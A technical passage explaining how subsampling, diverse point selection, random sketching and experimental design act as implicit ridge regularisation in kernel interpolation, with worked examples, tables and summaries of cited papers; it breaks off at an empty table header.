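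One limitation of the formula is that it measures the error of the weights, while users usually want accurate predictions. In the running example with σ² = 0.25, the formula gives a squared weight error of 22.7, although the excess prediction error is only 0.03. Nearly all of the weight error is noise stored in the 10,000 small modes, where it adds only about 0.002 to the prediction error.

### Leaving a trend unpenalised

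Analysts often know part of the answer in advance, such as a linear trend, and add it to the kernel fit without a penalty. The model is then semi-parametric:

f(x) = Σ c_i k(x, x_i) + Σ b_j p_j(x),

where the p_j are a few fixed functions, usually polynomials, and only the kernel part has a norm penalty. Fanuel, Schreurs and Suykens (2020), in *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems*, extended the identity to such models. Let V be the matrix of values of the fixed functions at the pool points. The probability of a subset is now proportional to the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix

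| K_CC/α | V_C |
|---|---|
| V_Cᵀ | 0 |

The average of the semi-parametric interpolators over these subsets equals the semi-parametric ridge fit to the whole pool with ridge α. The implicit ridge acts only on the part of the fit that the fixed functions can't represent. The average subset size is the number of fixed functions plus the effective dimension of K after projecting those functions out.

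For the two points with similarity 0.9, let the only fixed function be a constant and let α again be 0.1. The design never chooses the empty subset, because determining a constant takes at least one label. It chooses each single point with probability 1/4 and both with probability 1/2, so the average subset size is 1.5. When it chooses a single point, the prediction is that point's label everywhere. For labels a and b, the average prediction at the first point is 0.75a + 0.25b. This keeps the mean of the labels and halves their difference. The ordinary DPP also halved the difference, but it shrank the mean by 5%.

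Adding an unpenalised line to the model matters most where data are scarce. A Gaussian kernel cannot represent a straight line, or even a non-zero constant, so its fit falls back towards 0 away from the data. Fanuel and colleagues fitted 40 noisy samples of a line with two bumps, and only the model with an unpenalised line followed the trend in the gaps and beyond the ends of the data.

They also tested the design on interpolation. From 5,000 points in a square, they chose subsets to reconstruct a smooth surface with two peaks and a dip, using a thin-plate spline (a standard kernel for surfaces, with an unpenalised linear part). The determinantal design had a lower test error than uniform sampling at the same subset size. It also beat uniform sampling on three real data sets, which covered Boston house prices, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and Parkinson's disease, especially with few samples.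 The design doesn't use labels, so it suits cases in which labels are expensive. They set the kernel bandwidth without labels too, from the distances between inputs. All of these tests used fixed-size subsets, for which the identity is only approximate.

### Dense and sparse regions

The three-point example suggests that a diverse design should help most at isolated points. In their paper on kernel methods, Fanuel and colleagues tested this on data with a dense bulk and a sparse tail. They assign a test point to the bulk if its ridge leverage score is at or below the 70% quantile, and to the tail otherwise. One toy example used 1,000 Gaussian points whose labels depended linearly on one coordinate, with a little noise. Diverse points gave only slightly lower overall error than uniform ones, but clearly lower error at points with high leverage scores.

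They repeated the comparison on four real data sets, ranging from 4,177 to 515,345 points. They chose 294 points from the smallest, the abalone data, and 4,217 from the largest, which is used to predict the year of a song. All designs were similarly accurate in the bulk, but the diverse subsets were much more accurate in the tail.

These fits used the Nyström method with a ridge tuned by cross-validation, so they were not interpolators. The method builds the fitted function from the kernel functions of the chosen points but uses the labels of all the training points. The experiments show that diverse points cover sparse regions better and keep K_CC well conditioned, but not how much ridge the choice of points supplies. The accompanying theorem is also weak. It bounds the average of √(subset risk / full risk) by 1 + α × (effective dimension) / (ridge of the fit), where both risks are errors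 at the training inputs. If that ridge equalled α, the bound for the abalone data would be 295.

Schreurs and colleagues drew several small subsets, interpolated each without a ridge, and averaged the predictions, following the identity. They compared uniform sampling, leverage-score sampling and fixed-size DPPs on abalone, wine-quality, bike-sharing and protein-structure data. Diverse subsets again did about as well as uniform ones in the bulk and much better in the tail. Averaging more fits lowered the error, but the error stopped falling before the subsets together contained as many points as the training set, so the ensemble did not need to use all the data. They describe these as first results and expect ensembles to help mainly when the data contain redundant points.

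Diversity makes little difference when the data have no tail or clusters. Mutný and colleagues used DPPs to pick blocks of variables in an optimisation method whose speed depends on the same average inverse. For Gaussian data, the method converged equally fast with a DPP and with uniform sampling. With eight equally likely clusters, it converged much faster with the DPP, since a uniform sample can miss a cluster. Fanuel and colleagues warn that too much diversity can make the approximation of K worse when a data set contains outliers, because pushing the determinant to an extreme gives a subset that consists largely of outliers.

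### Cheaper designs

*Have ASkotch* (2024), on solving very large kernel regressions, calls direct sampling from a DPP impractical because it takes too much computation. Most of that computation goes into drawing the first subset, though. Mutný and colleagues cite a method that draws each later subset in time that depends only on the subset's size, which suits an ensemble.

Most large applications use ridge leverage scores instead, drawing each point independently with a probability based on its score. Like the DPP, this favours isolated points, but it does not stop near-duplicates from appearing together. In the three-point example with an average size of two, each near-duplicate has a score of 0.59. Independent draws with these probabilities include both near-duplicates 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the DPP. With many points the difference may matter less. In one experiment by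 Mutný and colleagues, the two designs led to almost the same convergence, and *Have ASkotch* shows that approximate leverage-score sampling satisfies a slightly perturbed version of a DPP formula.

Opinions differ on whether leverage scores are worth computing. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), a survey, reports that sampling by leverage scores can improve substantially on uniform sampling. With about r log r points, leverage-score sampling approximates a kernel matrix nearly as well as the best rank-r matrix does. The survey still advises against it for general-purpose Nyström approximation.

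## Is leaving data out the same as adding a ridge?

Leaving data out has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge, provided that one averages over many choices of what to leave out. Suppose we draw a random subset of k of the n samples, interpolate it without a ridge, repeat this for many subsets and average the predictions. The average predicts like a single ridge fit to all n samples, with the ridge

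δ = κ(n − k),

where κ is the implicit ridge for k samples. The fit to just one subset lacks this benefit and can be far worse. For determinantal point processes, the average equals a ridge fit exactly. For uniformly random subsets the match is approximate, and it improves as n and the number of features p grow.

### Why the two fits agree

A sample x_i with label y_i appears in a fraction k/n of the subsets, and the fits to those subsets reproduce y_i exactly. The other fits predict y_i from other samples. The error of the averaged fit at x_i is therefore 1 − k/n times the average error of the fits that leave sample i out.

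Ridge regression's error on training sample i is also a fraction of the error it would make on that sample if trained without it. The fraction is exactly δ times the i-th diagonal entry of (K + δI)⁻¹. The n diagonal entries add up to about 1/κ, so if they are all equal, the fraction is about δ/(nκ), which equals 1 − k/n when δ = κ(n − k).

The equation for the implicit ridge gives the same result. The learnabilities add up to k for a ridgeless fit to k samples and to n − δ/κ for a ridge fit to n samples. If δ = κ(n − k), both sums are k, so both fits have the same κ and on average recover the same share λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of every mode.

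For example, suppose there are 100 features with eigenvalue 1, n = 200 samples and subsets of size k = 50. Then 100/(1 + κ) = 50, so κ = 1 and the equivalent ridge on all the data is 150, or 0.75 per sample. Each sample is in a quarter of the subsets, and the ridge fit at each sample lies a quarter of the way from the prediction based on the other samples to the sample's label.

One can also leave out fewer samples and add a smaller ridge. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (Patil and Du, 2023) shows that the equivalent pairs of subset size and ridge lie on a straight line. In the example, the ridge for subsets of m samples is m − 50, so averaging fits to 100 samples with a ridge of 50 gives the same predictions as averaging ridgeless fits to 50 samples. The equivalence holds even if the labels don't follow a linear model, and it covers the training error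 and the error on inputs from a different distribution as well as the ordinary test error.

Patil and Du also find the equivalent ridge without knowing the eigenvalues, by choosing δ so that the trace of (K + δI)⁻¹ equals the average trace of K_CC⁻¹ over the subsets C. Both are about 1 in the example. On CIFAR-10 images, fits on the same estimated line differed little in their errors and predictions compared with fits on different lines.

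### One subset against many

The ridgeless fit to one subset and the equivalent ridge fit have the same κ, so they miss the same amount of signal on average, but the subset fit varies more around that average. Suppose the target has power 1 and the noise has variance 1.5. The bracket in the risk formula is then 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 for both fits, and the squared learnabilities add up to 25. The bracket is multiplied by 50/(50 − 25) = 2 for the subset fit and by 200/(200 − 25) = 1.14 for the ridge fit. Subtracting the noise variance leaves an excess error of 2.0 for the subset fit, twice that of predicting 0 everywhere, and 0.5 for the ridge fit.

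Patil, Du and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Bagging in overparameterized learning*, derived the error for any number of subsets. Averaging over M subsets reduces the gap in error between one subset and the full average to 1/M of its size, so the excess error here is 0.5 + 1.5/M. The table gives the excess error for other subset sizes.

| Subset size k | Equivalent ridge δ | One subset | 10 subsets | All subsets |
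|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 720 | 1.18 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 150 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 30 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| 95 | 5.5 | 28.6 | 4.0 | 1.24 |
| 150 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.65 | 1.5 |

Near k = 100 each fit is close to its interpolation threshold, so a single fit is very poor and an average needs many subsets to perform well. With only 10 subsets, the best subset size is about 41 instead of 50.

Even a single subset fit gives weights that are each close to the corresponding ridge weight. Patil and Du prove that any fixed combination of its weights approaches the same combination of the ridge weights as n and p grow. In the example, each weight scatters around the ridge weight with a variance of only 0.015, but the 100 weights together add 1.5 to the error.

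The lowest excess error in the table, 0.50, is also the lowest that any ridge can reach on this problem. Du, Patil and Kuchibhotla (2023) prove in *Subsample Ridge Ensembles* that, for a linear target, the best subset size does as well as the best ridge, whether or not the eigenvalues are equal. They also prove that choosing both together does no better than choosing either one alone.

Patil and colleagues show in their work on bagging that the best subset size is always smaller than the number of features, so the individual fits interpolate even when the full data set would allow ordinary least squares. With 200 samples and 100 features, least squares on all the data has an excess error of 1.5. Averaging least-squares fits to subsets of more than 100 samples only brings the error back to 1.5, as in the last row of the table. Averaging interpolators fitted to 50 samples each reduces it to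 a third of that.

The subsets should also overlap. If we split the 200 samples into five separate blocks of 40 and average the five ridgeless fits, the excess error is 0.61. Patil and colleagues prove that the best average over random overlapping subsets always beats the best average over separate blocks.

The gain is much smaller when interpolation does little harm. In the earlier kernel with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001, subsets of 50 out of 100 samples have κ = 0.025, which corresponds to a ridge of about 1.2 on all the data. The risk formula gives a test error of 0.277 for the average over subsets, 0.280 for interpolating all 100 samples and 0.31 for interpolating one subset.

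The equivalence also helps prove a conjecture by Nakkiran and colleagues that more data never hurts a ridge fit with the best possible ridge. This is hard to prove directly because the best error has no simple formula. But for subsets of a fixed size k, neither κ nor the bracket in the risk formula depends on n, and the factor n/(n − Σ L_i²) falls as n grows. The average over subsets therefore improves with more data at every k, and so does the average at the best k, which matches the best ridge. Patil and Du proved the conjecture this way for n and p growing in proportion, with the signal and noise strengths held fixed.

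### Leaving out features

The first result of this kind was about leaving out features. In *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (2019), LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk averaged ordinary least squares fits, each to a random subset of the features and samples. With independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the error of a large ensemble depends on the share of features in each fit but not on the number of samples in each fit. At the best share, the error equals that of ridge regression with the best penalty.

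In the example, the best share of features for each fit is a half. Each feature is then in half of the fits, so on average the ensemble recovers half of that feature's weight, as a ridge fit with κ = 1 does, and the excess error is again 0.50. But LeJeune and colleagues only studied fits with more samples than features, none of which interpolated, and left ensembles of interpolators to later work.

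### Random mixtures

Instead of choosing 50 of the 200 samples, we can combine all 200 into 50 random mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its label is the sum of the labels with the same weights. Engineers call this sketching and use it to shrink large problems. *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse* (LeJeune, Patil and colleagues, 2022) calculates the ridge that sketching adds.

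Suppose we fit q mixtures with an explicit ridge δ. Let Δ be the equivalent ridge on all n samples, and let D be the effective dimension of that ridge fit. If the mixing weights are independent random numbers, scaled so that mixing preserves squared lengths on average, then

δ = Δ(1 − D/q).

If the mixtures are orthogonal, meaning that their weight vectors are at right angles to one another and of equal length, the result becomes

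δ = Δ(1 − D/q)/(1 − D/n).

For δ = 0 and q below the rank of K, both formulas give D = q. Random subsets satisfy the same condition, so 50 mixtures of either kind act like a ridge of 150 in the example. With an explicit ridge (δ > 0), the orthogonal mixtures regularise less than the other kind. The table gives the equivalent ridge Δ for the same 200 samples and 100 features.

| Number of mixtures q | No explicit ridge, either kind | Explicit ridge of 50, independent | Explicit ridge of 50, orthogonal |
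|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 243 | 226 |
| 150 | 0 | 85 | 61 |
| 200 | 0 | 74 | 50 |

In the last row, 200 orthogonal mixtures of 200 samples only rotate the data, so the ridge stays at 50. Independent mixtures give a different result because they stretch some directions of the data and shrink others, and when there is a ridge, this distortion acts as additional shrinkage.

The same formulas apply to mixtures of features, with XᵀX in place of K and p in place of n. Again, it is the average fit that is equivalent to the ridge fit. The fit to one set of mixtures has the error of the ridge fit plus an extra term, and averaging the fits to independent sets divides that term by the number of sets.

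A small number of mixtures can regularise too much. LeJeune and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples with 400 features and averaged 30 fits, each to 100 mixtures. The best explicit ridge was negative because, by the formula, 100 mixtures without a ridge act like a ridge of about 5,700, while the best ridge for this problem is about 900.

Software seldom uses fully random orthogonal mixtures, because they are slow to compute. A common fast substitute, the subsampled Hadamard transform, behaved almost exactly like them in one test. But it requires the data size to be a power of 2. When the size was slightly above a power of 2, padding the data with zeros up to the next one added a lot of regularisation.

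### Diverse subsets and orthogonal mixtures

Orthogonal mixtures overlap less than independent ones, much as diverse subsets contain fewer near-duplicates than uniform ones. But orthogonal mixtures regularise less, whereas the previous section described diversity as a form of regularisation. These results are compatible because the two comparisons hold different things fixed and measure the effect in different directions.

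With no explicit ridge, the recovered shares add up to k for every design that uses k points or mixtures, so no design regularises more than another overall. Both kinds of random mixture treat all directions alike, so each adds the same ridge in every direction. Diverse subsets put less ridge on isolated points and more on the differences between near-duplicates than uniform subsets do, as in the three-point example.

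With an explicit ridge, the shares add up to less than k, and the total can vary with the design. It falls less far below k for orthogonal mixtures than for independent ones. This advantage concerns the total amount of regularisation at a fixed explicit ridge, and it disappears when that ridge is 0.

### Choosing the subset size instead of the ridge

In practice, one can set the ridge to 0 and tune k. Du and colleagues point out that k has natural limits, 0 and n, whereas the user has to guess the largest ridge worth trying. They compared the two approaches on measurements of about 50,000 human blood cells, predicting the abundance of 50 proteins from 500 summaries of gene activity. The training sets ranged from 516 to 7,864 cells. Averages of only 5 or 10 ridgeless fits, with k chosen by generalised cross-validation, predicted about as well as ridge regression on all the cells. (They also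 prove that this way of choosing k can go wrong for an average of two fits.)

Fitting on subsets does not necessarily save computation. The work of solving a kernel system grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so 64 fits to 50 points take about as much work as one fit to 200. In the example, 64 fits have an excess error of 0.52, slightly above the 0.50 of the ridge fit. However, each fit needs little memory, and many computers can share the work.

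The theorems assume independent samples, n and p growing in proportion, and features built from independent components, with a feature covariance whose eigenvalues lie between two positive constants. These bounds exclude the long tails of tiny eigenvalues that make overfitting benign. Patil and Du saw similar behaviour in experiments with random non-linear features, but they only conjecture the rule for those features.

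If some samples are near-duplicates and others are isolated, the diagonal entries of (K + δI)⁻¹ differ widely, so the argument for a single ridge fails. This is why uniform sampling gave a different ridge in each direction in the three-point example.

The results also depend on using squared error. For other convex measures of error, Patil and colleagues show that averaging fits from more subsets still never increases the average error, but they have no exact formula. The match with a ridge also does not automatically extend to other penalties. Du and colleagues leave open whether averaging unpenalised fits can replace the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

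## Which points should be labelled when labels are few?

When labels are few and contain little noise, the best inputs to label are unlike one another but typical of the data. The gain over random labelling is usually largest for the first labels, and it depends on how well the kernel suits the target. As the number of labels approaches the number of features, the choice of points also has to limit how much label noise affects the predictions.

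### How wrong can the interpolator be?

Suppose first that the labels contain no noise. The square root of the bracket in Epperly's error bound is the power function P(x):

P(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x),

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ P(x)·‖f*‖.

Epperly shows that for every x there is a target that attains the bound, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the target. Audone, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kriging via Variably Scaled Kernels* that P(x)² is also, up to a constant factor, the variance that a Gaussian process model assigns to the unknown value at x. Since P does not depend on the labels, one can choose every point before labelling any.

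The nearest labelled input alone gives a simple bound on P. If every input has similarity 1 with itself, and the only labelled input has similarity c to x, then P(x)² = 1 − c². Further labels cannot raise it. For the Laplace kernel with bandwidth γ, P(x)² is therefore at most 1 − exp(−2h/γ), which is at most 2h/γ, where h is the largest distance from any input to its nearest labelled one. On a line, the exact value midway between two labelled neighbours 2h apart is tanh(h/γ), which is about half the bound when h is small relative to γ.

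P(x)² can shrink faster with h when the kernel is smoother. If the kernel's function space is a Sobolev space of order s in d dimensions, a standard result in approximation theory bounds P(x)² by a constant times h^(2s−d) once h is small enough. For the Laplace kernel, the exponent is 1 in every dimension. But n evenly spread points leave gaps of about n^(−1/d), so halving the Laplace kernel's bound takes twice as many points on a line and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

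Some applications need an error bound at every input, not only on average. In *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models*, Bold, Schimperna and colleagues (2026) prove that a controller using a learned model of a machine brings the machine to its target state if the model's error is small in proportion to the size of the state and the control signal. They use kernel interpolation to meet this condition.

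### Why the most uncertain point is the most different one

Adding an input x to the labelled set multiplies the determinant of the kernel matrix by P(x)²:

P(x)² = det(K with x added) / det(K).

Labelling the input with the largest P(x) therefore gives the largest possible determinant at that step. A determinantal point process uses this determinant as its sampling weight. Of the three earlier points, two have similarity 0.9 and one is isolated. After labelling one near-duplicate, P² is 0.19 at the other and 1 at the isolated point, so the greedy rule picks the isolated point next.

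With noisy labels, P also measures how far the noise can spread. Let r be the part of k(·, x) that the earlier inputs cannot reproduce. Its value at x and its squared norm both equal P(x)². To match a label y at a new input x, the interpolator f must add (y − f(x))/P(x)² times r, which raises the interpolator's squared norm by (y − f(x))²/P(x)².

In the two-weight example, the second observation at (2, 1.1) did so much harm because P² there was only 0.008. At (1, −2), P² was 5, so the same noise would have done little harm.

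The same argument shows that noise ξ in the new label changes the prediction at another input x′ by at most |ξ|·P(x′)/P(x), where P is measured before the label is added. If x has the largest P, no prediction changes by more than |ξ|. If P(x) is a tenth of the largest, some prediction may change by as much as 10|ξ|. So labelling a point very close to a labelled one adds little coverage and makes predictions much more sensitive to noise. But the most uncertain input may be an outlier whose label doesn't help predict the rest, and labelling a more typical input can be worth some extra sensitivity to noise.

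### How much can the choice of points gain?

The average of P² over new inputs measures the coverage of a whole set. It equals the average noise-free test error for a target whose power in each mode is λ_i. Putting v_i² = λ_i into the risk formula gives, for n independent draws,

average P² ≈ E_0 Σ (1 − L_i)² λ_i = κ E_0 Σ L_i(1 − L_i) = nκ.

The implicit ridge, on the scale of δ, is thus also the average squared uncertainty that remains after labelling random points. No choice of n points can bring this uncertainty below the sum of the eigenvalues after the n-th, because n labels determine at most n directions. The figures below are for the earlier kernel, which has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001.

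| Labels n | Average P², independent draws | Lowest possible for any choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.70 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.99 |

With ten labels, choosing the points carefully could cut the average error by up to 73%. With a hundred, it could cut it by at most 10%, because most of the remaining error is in small modes that no choice of a hundred labels can determine. The long flat tail of small modes that makes overfitting benign therefore also limits how much careful selection can help.

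### A criterion for minimum-norm models

Classical optimal design, the statistical theory of choosing inputs, assumes at least as many samples as features. Least squares then has no bias, so only the variance matters. A V-optimal design minimises the average variance of the predictions, σ² · trace(C M⁻¹), where M = XᵀX and C is the average of xxᵀ over test inputs.

With fewer samples n than features p, M has no inverse. Shoham and Avron (2021), in *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning*, go back to the full expected excess error of the minimum-norm fit, which also contains a bias. The bias depends on the unknown weights w*, so they replace it with an upper bound and divide everything by ‖w*‖². In kernel terms, the criterion is the average over the pool of

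P(x)² + t‖K⁻¹k(x)‖², where t = σ²/‖w*‖².

The first term is the bias bound, and the second is the variance of the prediction at x. If the true weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and t is σ² divided by that variance, the criterion is proportional to the expected error itself. The algorithm starts with no points and repeatedly adds the point that lowers the criterion most.

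With fewer than p labels, the classical criterion fails even if we replace M⁻¹ with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts M only in the directions that the labelled inputs span. The criterion then measures only the prediction variance, which is zero when there are no labels. Suppose we can label one of two perpendicular inputs of length 1, and test inputs have variance 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Labelling the first adds σ² to the prediction variance and labelling the second adds only 0.01σ², so the classical criterion ranks the second higher, although its label is almost no help in predicting the test outputs.

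Another repair, called transductive experimental design, is to add a small ridge to M before inverting it. Shoham and Avron prove that as the ridge shrinks to zero, the method essentially reduces to t = 0, which ignores the variance. If the final fit uses the same ridge, the method is equivalent to setting t equal to that ridge. It therefore sets the balance between bias and variance without accounting for the noise.

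The experiment testing the criterion used 100-dimensional inputs whose variances fell exponentially from about 1 to 0.08. The true weights were standard Gaussian, and the noise had standard deviation 0.2. The algorithms chose up to 120 points from a pool of 500. The risk formula shows how the source of error changes under random selection.

| Labels n | Excess error from missed signal | Excess error from noise |
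|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

For comparison, predicting 0 has an error of about 36. Shoham and Avron call these regimes bias-dominated, mixed and variance-dominated. In their simulation, random selection gave the familiar peak near 100 labels, and a greedy design based on variance alone did badly while the bias was large. Their own design reduced the peak and beat the variance-only design, though they have no proof that it always does. They also set t to the true value of 0.04, which a user would have to guess.

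Most kernel models have far more features than samples, so Shoham and Avron conjecture that t = 0 is a good default. They tested this on MNIST with a Gaussian kernel, choosing up to 100 images from a pool of 10,000. Setting t = 0 gave a lower error than t = 0.5 at zero ridge, and a lower error than t = 0.5625 at a ridge of 0.5625. They then chose 50 samples from each of 112 public classification data sets and counted how often each setting did better, treating differences below 5% as ties.

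| Ridge | t = 0 better | t = ridge better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 | 5 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| 1 | 43 | 21 | 48 |
| 10 | 68 | 19 | 25 |

The large differences occur at large ridges. Near zero the two settings almost coincide, so the table is weak evidence about interpolators.

The same algorithm can choose training data for a neural network. Shoham and Avron computed the neural tangent kernel on 59,940 MNIST images and used it to choose up to 800 of them in a single batch, without seeing any labels. They then trained a widened version of LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, on the chosen images from five random starting points. With 400 chosen images, the network was as accurate as with about 600 random ones, and the result was similar for the ordinary LeNet5. The advantage shrank as the training set grew.

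### Randomly pivoted Cholesky

The greedy algorithm uses the whole kernel matrix of the pool, which takes a lot of computation when the pool is large. Epperly, in the December 2025 version of the thesis, chooses points by a random rule that takes less computation.

1. Record k(x, x) for every input in the pool. This is P(x)² before there are any labels.
2. Draw one input z at random, with probability proportional to its current P².
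3. For every x in the pool, compute r(x), the part of k(x, z) that the inputs drawn earlier do not explain, and subtract r(x)²/P(z)² from P(x)².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is spent, then label the chosen inputs and interpolate.

Step 3 is one step of the Cholesky factorisation and needs only one column of K. Choosing k of N inputs takes on the order of k²N operations. If the pool is infinite, one can instead draw inputs from their distribution and keep each with probability P(x)²/k(x, x). This gets slow for smooth kernels, because P soon becomes small almost everywhere.

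The rule picks both near-duplicates 11% of the time when choosing two of the three earlier points, close to the DPP's 9%, whereas greedy selection never picks both.

Random pivoting is less likely than greedy selection to spend labels on outliers. Suppose a pool contains 990 ordinary inputs, all with similarity 0.9 to one another, and 10 outliers with similarity 0 to everything else. Once greedy selection has labelled one ordinary input, it takes all 10 outliers before a second ordinary one, because P² is 1 for the outliers and 0.19 for the remaining ordinary inputs. At the same point, random pivoting has only about a 5% chance of picking an outlier next, because there are so many ordinary inputs, and over ten further draws it picks fewer than one outlier on average.

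Epperly proves an error guarantee for noise-free labels. Let η be the share of the total eigenvalue sum that lies after the r-th eigenvalue. If the number of labels is at least

r/ε + r log(1/(εη)),

then the mean squared error, averaged over the random choice of points, is at most

(1 + ε)‖f*‖² Σ_{i>r} λ_i.

For the kernel in the table of average P², r = 10 and ε = 1 give 34 labels and a bound of 2‖f*‖². The bound is loose here, since the risk formula gives an average P² of 1.39 for 34 independent draws. But the bound doesn't assume Gaussian features, so it also holds for data with small clusters, which independent draws can miss altogether.

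Epperly tested the method on 100,000 points from SUSY, a particle-physics data set, using a Laplace kernel and no ridge. It beat uniform sampling at most sample sizes, most clearly below 100 labels. Epperly also fitted models built on the same chosen points but using the labels of the entire pool. Their errors were much smaller, so labels that already exist are worth using even when the points are chosen carefully.

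In a second test, the target was a function of two Gaussian inputs with a sharp peak at the centre. The method had a lower mean squared error than independent draws or a regular grid. With 200 points, its errors were small near the centre and grew towards the edges, where inputs are rare and the method places few points.

### Leverage scores

Another approach to linear regression on p known features is to draw inputs independently, with probabilities proportional to their leverage scores. The leverage score of input i is a_iᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹a_i, where A is the matrix of all candidate inputs and a_i is its i-th row. The learner labels the drawn rows, divides each row and its label by the square root of its probability, and solves least squares. On the order of p log p + p/ε labels are enough for a loss within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible.

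A more recent result lowers this number when the analyst knows limits on the weights. Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, enclose the allowed weights in an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q and use the scores

a_iᵀ(AᵀA + λQ)⁻¹a_i, where λ sets the strength of the limits.

If Q is the identity, these are ridge leverage scores, which treat all directions alike. A general Q gives lower scores to inputs that mainly help estimate tightly constrained weights. For example, suppose two labels each depend on a separate weight, and the second weight and its label are both known to lie within 0.1 of zero. Setting that weight to 0 then gives a squared error of at most 0.01 on the second label, so that label may not be worth collecting.

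When the allowed set is convex, the number of labels needed still grows as 1/ε but, up to logarithmic factors, depends on an effective dimension instead of p. This dimension is at most p and can be much smaller. For arbitrary non-convex sets, Gajjar and colleagues prove that every method needs order p/ε² labels in the worst case. The guarantees for their own scores assume a rough estimate of the best achievable loss.

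The method was tested on a heated rod, where each label requires solving a differential equation. The model had 35 polynomial features with limits on their coefficients. With 35 labels, the method's median loss over 120 trials was 1.243 times the best possible. Uniform sampling was the best alternative at 1.330, ahead of both ordinary and ridge leverage scores. The gap narrowed with more labels.

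These results transfer poorly to interpolation. Dividing each sampled equation by the square root of its probability makes the sampled loss an unbiased estimate of the full loss, but it doesn't affect an exact fit. A model that satisfies every sampled equation still does so after the equations are rescaled, so the minimum-norm solution stays the same. In the heated-rod test, the limits on the coefficients regularised the fit. Without them, 35 labels for 35 features would put the fit at the interpolation threshold.

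### Small and large budgets

A strategy that works for the first labels can work poorly later. In another MNIST test, Shoham and Avron compared their one-time selection with uncertainty sampling, which repeatedly trains the network and labels the 100 images for which its predictions are least certain. The one-time selection was clearly better at first, when the network had too few labels to estimate its uncertainty well, but uncertainty sampling overtook it once the training set was large enough.

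*Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) analyses this trade-off for linear classifiers. The learner labels a random set of inputs, trains a first model on them, and uses its remaining labels on the inputs closest to that model's decision boundary. It then trains a final model on all the labelled data. The test error is lowest at an intermediate split. If the first set is too small, the first model picks uninformative points, and if it is too large, few labels are left for the points it picks. Experiments on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays showed the same U-shaped error curve.

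The error also has a double-descent peak, even though the total number of labels and the size of the model are fixed. The peak appears when the first random set has about as many samples as there are dimensions. The first model, trained with only a tiny ridge, is then close to its interpolation threshold and selects a biased set of points for the second model.

Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2022 that with small budgets it can be better to label easy examples, which lie far from the decision boundary. Hacohen and colleagues found something similar for a related problem. Cui and Lu show that this depends on whether the learner knows the boundary or has to estimate it. When the pool had as many inputs as dimensions, easy examples were better if the learner already knew the true boundary. If the learner had to estimate it from the same small budget, easy examples were consistently worse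 than hard ones because they reinforced the mistakes in that estimate. At some budgets, a mixture of easy and hard examples did best.

### When random labels are safer

The power function can be a poor guide to which points to label when the kernel doesn't suit the target. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the kernel is 1 + xx′, which allows only straight lines. Greedy selection labels the two ends, after which P is 0 everywhere. If the target is x², both labels are 1, so the fit is the constant 1 and its mean squared error is 0.53. Fitting two independently drawn points gives the same error on average. But as the number of independent draws grows, least squares approaches the best straight line, which has an error of 0.09. The classical optimal design for a line puts half the labels at each end, so its error stays at 0.53 however many labels are used.

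Flexible kernels have a milder version of the problem. Midway between two labelled inputs half a bandwidth apart, P² is 0.24 for the Laplace kernel and 0.008 for the Gaussian kernel. A user who wrongly assumes the Gaussian kernel would think the gap was covered and label points elsewhere. Audone and colleagues point out that a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs assumes the same smoothness everywhere. P does not depend on the labels, so it cannot be used to detect a jump in the target. They fix this by giving each input an extra coordinate that separates the two sides of the jump, which requires knowing roughly where the jump is.

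A shift in the test distribution can favour either approach. Shoham and Avron's criterion averages over the pool, so it selects points well only if future inputs resemble the pool. If the future inputs are all ordinary, the ten labels that greedy selection used on outliers are wasted. If the inputs come from the sparse part of the pool, diverse points are much better than random ones, as the bulk-and-tail experiments of Fanuel and colleagues showed.

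Independent labels can also reveal a bad choice of kernel. Ordinary cross-validation and the estimate based on the trace of K⁻¹ both assume that the labelled inputs are drawn like the test inputs. A designed set breaks this assumption, so its own labels give an unreliable estimate of the test error. Using a small part of the labelling budget on random inputs lets the analyst check a model fitted to the rest.

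## When should a ridge be added after all?

A ridge helps when the implicit ridge κ is too small for the noise in the labels. In the risk formula, the explicit ridge δ affects the test error only by changing κ. One value, κ*, gives the lowest error, and the equation for κ gives the ridge that produces it:

δ* = κ*(n − Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ*)).

The best ridge is positive if interpolation alone gives a κ below κ*, zero if it gives exactly κ*, and negative if it gives a κ above κ*.

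*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough rule for the size of the ridge. It shows that for d features of equal variance, the best ridge is dσ²/r², where σ² is the noise variance and r² is the squared length of the true weights. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) adds features that contain only noise. These features also act as a ridge, so the best explicit ridge is dσ²/r² minus the ridge they already supply.

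In the running example, there are 100 samples and the target has power 1 in the ten large modes. The 10,000 small modes already supply a ridge of 1, so the rule gives an added ridge of 10σ² − 1.

| Noise variance σ² | Rough rule | Best ridge, risk formula | Test error, no ridge | Test error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
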